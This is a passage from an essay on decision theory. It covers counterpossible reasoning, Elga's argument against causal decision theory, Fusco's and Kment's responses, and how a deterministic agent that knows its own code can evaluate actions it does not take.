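A theory of counterpossibles needs a similar restriction. If an agent supposes that a function returned 6 and combines this with the function's definition, it gets a contradiction, so the theory has to limit what the agent can infer from the supposition. Gallow's conditionals hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't causally influence, but this rule doesn't distinguish between mathematical facts. The agent's choice causes neither the output of its function nor the digit of pi, yet FDT requires the output to vary and the digit to stay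 the same.

### A bet on the laws and a Newcomb problem

Adam Elga turned these cases into a general argument against CDT, which Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, restates and answers. An agent is very confident of a deterministic theory *D*. Let *H* be the statement that the universe was once in a state from which *D* leads to her raising her hand. She faces two problems:

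- **A bet on the laws.** If she raises her hand, she wins a prize if *D* is true. If she doesn't, she wins the same prize if *D* is false.
- **A Newcomb problem.** She gets $1,000,000 if *H* is true, whatever she does. If she doesn't raise her hand, she gets another $1,000.

Elga thinks she should raise her hand in the bet, because she is confident of *D*. A CDT agent also wants to keep her hand down in the Newcomb problem, because she can't affect *H*. To choose, she needs probabilities under each supposition:

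| | *D* and *H* true | Only *D* true | Only *H* true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose she raises her hand | *a* | 0 | *b* | *c* |
| Suppose she doesn't | 0 | *e* | *d* | *f* |

The zeros are there because *D* and *H* together guarantee that she raises her hand, and *D* without *H* guarantees that she doesn't. Elga takes the other six numbers to be positive. The contradiction takes three steps:

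1. She prefers to raise her hand in the bet only if *a* > *d* + *f*.
2. In the Newcomb problem, raising her hand is worth $1,000,000 × (*a* + *b*), and keeping it down is worth $1,000,000 × *d* + $1,000. A two-boxer would keep it down however small the extra payment was, which requires *a* + *b* ≤ *d*.
3. By step 2, *a* is less than *d*. By step 1, it is greater.

So no way of supposing gives both answers. If she remains confident of *D* when she supposes that she raises her hand, she must also become confident of *H*, and raising her hand then seems to be worth a million dollars.

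In his 2009 talk, Drescher held that anyone who wanted a statement like *H* to be true need only raise a hand. Someone who agrees with him can bet on *D* and also raise a hand for the million, so Elga's argument is a problem only for those who take both boxes.

Fusco defends them by denying that the agent must use the same probabilities in both problems. As an agent makes up her mind, she becomes more confident of what she will do, and this changes her beliefs about anything that predicts her. In one of Fusco's examples, an accurate predictor has left the agent $10 in Hoboken if the prediction was that she would stay there, and $15 in Secaucus if the prediction was that she would go there. If she is 75% sure of staying, she values staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75. Once she is on the bus to Secaucus and sure of going, she values going at nearly $15. Fusco allows her to choose either town,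 because each looks better once she is confident of choosing it.

In the same way, Elga's agent can become confident that she will raise her hand when she bets on the laws, and that she will keep it down in the Newcomb problem. By the time she acts, her beliefs about *H* differ between the two problems. If she faces both at once, the payoffs add up, and keeping her hand down then always pays more only if the extra payment exceeds the prize for the bet.

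This blocks the step from one problem to the other, but the bet on the laws is by itself difficult for CDT. If the agent gives *H* the same probability whether she imagines raising her hand or not, as CDT usually requires for facts about the past, then *a* + *b* = *d*. So *a* can't be greater than *d*, and she never prefers to raise her hand, however confident she becomes that she will. To make the expected bet, she must let the past vary with her act. Fusco says that her approach doesn't have to settle whether the past or the laws would have been different, but an agent must settle this to calculate these numbers.

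### Using both theories

Kment thinks that the agent should never imagine such changes. On his view, she should hold fixed every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the laws and the past, and evaluate each act on the assumption that it is possible given those facts. He then derives a rule that combines EDT and CDT. Write ◇*A* for "act *A* is possible given the unaffected facts", and *Det* for "the unaffected facts settle whether she does *A*". The value of *A* is

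$$U(A) = P(Det \mid \Diamond A)\,V_{E}(A \mid Det) + P(\neg Det \mid \Diamond A)\,V_{C}(A \mid \neg Det)$$

where *V*ₑ is the value that EDT gives the act and *V*꜀ is the value that CDT gives it. An agent who is certain that the past and the laws determine her choice should follow EDT, so she keeps her arm down in Ahmed's bet and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent who is certain that they don't should take both boxes.

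The rule has an odd consequence in another of Kment's examples. Someone gets 1 point for asserting a truth and nothing for asserting a falsehood. She can assert a deterministic law *L* or deny it, and she knows that one of three things is true:

| | Probability |
|---|---|
| *L* is true, and the past guarantees that she will deny it | 60% |
| *L* is true, and the past guarantees that she will assert it | 10% |
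| *L* is false, and her choice is a matter of chance | 30% |

To evaluate asserting *L*, she sets aside the top row, where she can't assert it. That leaves 10% where *L* is true and 30% where it is false, so she would have a 1/4 chance of being right. To evaluate denying *L*, she sets aside the middle row. That leaves 60% where *L* is true and 30% where it is false, so she would have a 1/3 chance of being right. Under Kment's rule, she should therefore deny a law that she is 70% sure is true. In his version of the case, learning what she will say gives her no evidence about *L*, so an EDT agent asserts it and expects to be right 70% of the time. Kment finds his rule's answer plausible on reflection, since the top row's 60% is no reason to assert *L* if she can't assert it there.

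The rule would not help with the digit of pi. If an agent knows it is a deterministic program running on machinery that its decision can't change, it is certain that facts unaffected by its decision determine its choice. It would therefore follow EDT in Drescher's game, take both boxes, and count its wish for a zero as a reason to do so.

### Where laws and mathematics differ

Most of these philosophers hold that the laws of nature could have been different. Some possible worlds have a different past, and in others the actual laws fail, so the standard account can use these worlds to evaluate "if she had raised her arm". Lewis and Dorr disagree about which of them to use. There is no possible world in which this function returned 6, so the standard account has no worlds to use for "if this function had returned 6".

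A second difference is that an agent with enough time could work out a digit of pi by calculation alone, but no amount of calculation would tell her which laws are true. Each candidate set of laws describes a way the world could be, so she can be unsure which is true and still have perfectly consistent beliefs, whereas being unsure of a digit of pi means giving some probability to an impossibility.

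If the agent holds every law and every past fact fixed, only one act is possible, and the same is true if she holds every mathematical fact fixed. To compare acts, she has to let some fact vary. Philosophers who discuss laws can at least appeal to causation when they choose which fact to vary, but FDT needs a substitute for causation.

### Doing without such facts

One way to avoid searching for such a fact is to deny that it exists. Imagine a robot that learns that its source code is *A*, then takes action X rather than Y. Later it runs *A* and sees that the program always outputs X in that situation. The robot wants to keep believing that it could have taken Y, but a world in which *A* outputs Y is impossible.

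According to counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. While deciding, the robot didn't know what it would do, so it could ask what would follow from each action given what it knew. It might then choose the action with the best guaranteed result. Once it learns that it took X, every statement beginning "if I took Y" becomes trivially true because it didn't take Y, and these statements are no longer useful.

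This view makes the robot's options depend on who is considering them. An observer with more computing power may know the robot's choice in advance, and for that observer only one action was ever possible. The robot and the observer then can't easily agree on whether the robot chose well. The robot can also find spurious proofs if it becomes certain of its action too early, so it still needs a rule such as taking any action it has proved it won't take.

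The other alternative accepts that the robot could have taken Y but denies that its code would then have been *A*. One program can't produce two different policies, so a robot that took Y in that situation would have had some other program, *B*, and would have seen *B* when it looked. Its designers would have written something different, and the supposition changes the past as far back as necessary. The view's proposer, who had previously favoured nonrealism, came to prefer it but admitted that it was not yet a worked-out theory. It resembles Schwarz's "kind of agent" and Kocurek's *de dicto* reading, but it is meant for an agent that has read its own code, the case in which Kocurek thought the impossible supposition might be unavoidable.

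The proposer wanted the agent to use all the mathematics it had learned, but to choose a policy as if it had not yet made its observations. In Drescher's game, such an agent would compare complete policies with the digit's probability at 0.1, and take only box B when that box was full. In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, it would refuse to pay once it had worked out that the digit was even.

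A critic thought the worlds this agent has to imagine might be too strange to be useful. Suppose the agent has often chosen between left and right, and left has always paid $10. To consider going right, it has to imagine a world where its designers gave it a program that goes right despite that experience. Such worlds may differ from the real one in other ways. If going right pays $100 in many of them, the agent will go right, although in the real world this pays only $5. The proposer answered that imagining a program that maximizes its payoff and still goes right is even stranger. If the agent goes right, the more likely explanation is that it isn't purely a maximizer. But the proposer agreed that this reasoning has much in common with EDT, because it treats the kind of agent one is as a consequence of what one does.

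A commenter suggested imagining a program exactly like *A* except for a line that makes it return Y in this one situation. This minimal change keeps the imagined world close to the real one, but the proposer noted that a program with such an exception acts for a stupid reason, which is what the troll in Troll Bridge punishes.

A more modest view lets an agent suppose anything that fits everything it knows. It can then suppose "My function returns 6" even if that is in fact impossible. Before the agent has worked out its choice, it can suppose each output. Afterwards it can suppose only one, but it no longer needs to choose. This explains why deliberation makes sense for a deterministic program, and it doesn't require impossible worlds.

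The test determines which suppositions are allowed but not what follows from them. An agent that has seen a full box B in Drescher's game can reconcile "I take both boxes" with everything it knows only by concluding that the digit is zero. To reach any other conclusion, it has to set aside some of what it knows. People do this whenever they reason about things that didn't happen. Someone who asks whether the floor would be dry if a vase had not broken has to forget that it broke, along with anything that implies it, and may have several ways of doing so. One commenter, interested in designing artificial agents, welcomed this freedom. But in Drescher's game, the agent can forget either that the box is full or that the digit is probably not zero. Both options leave it with consistent beliefs, but they lead to different choices.
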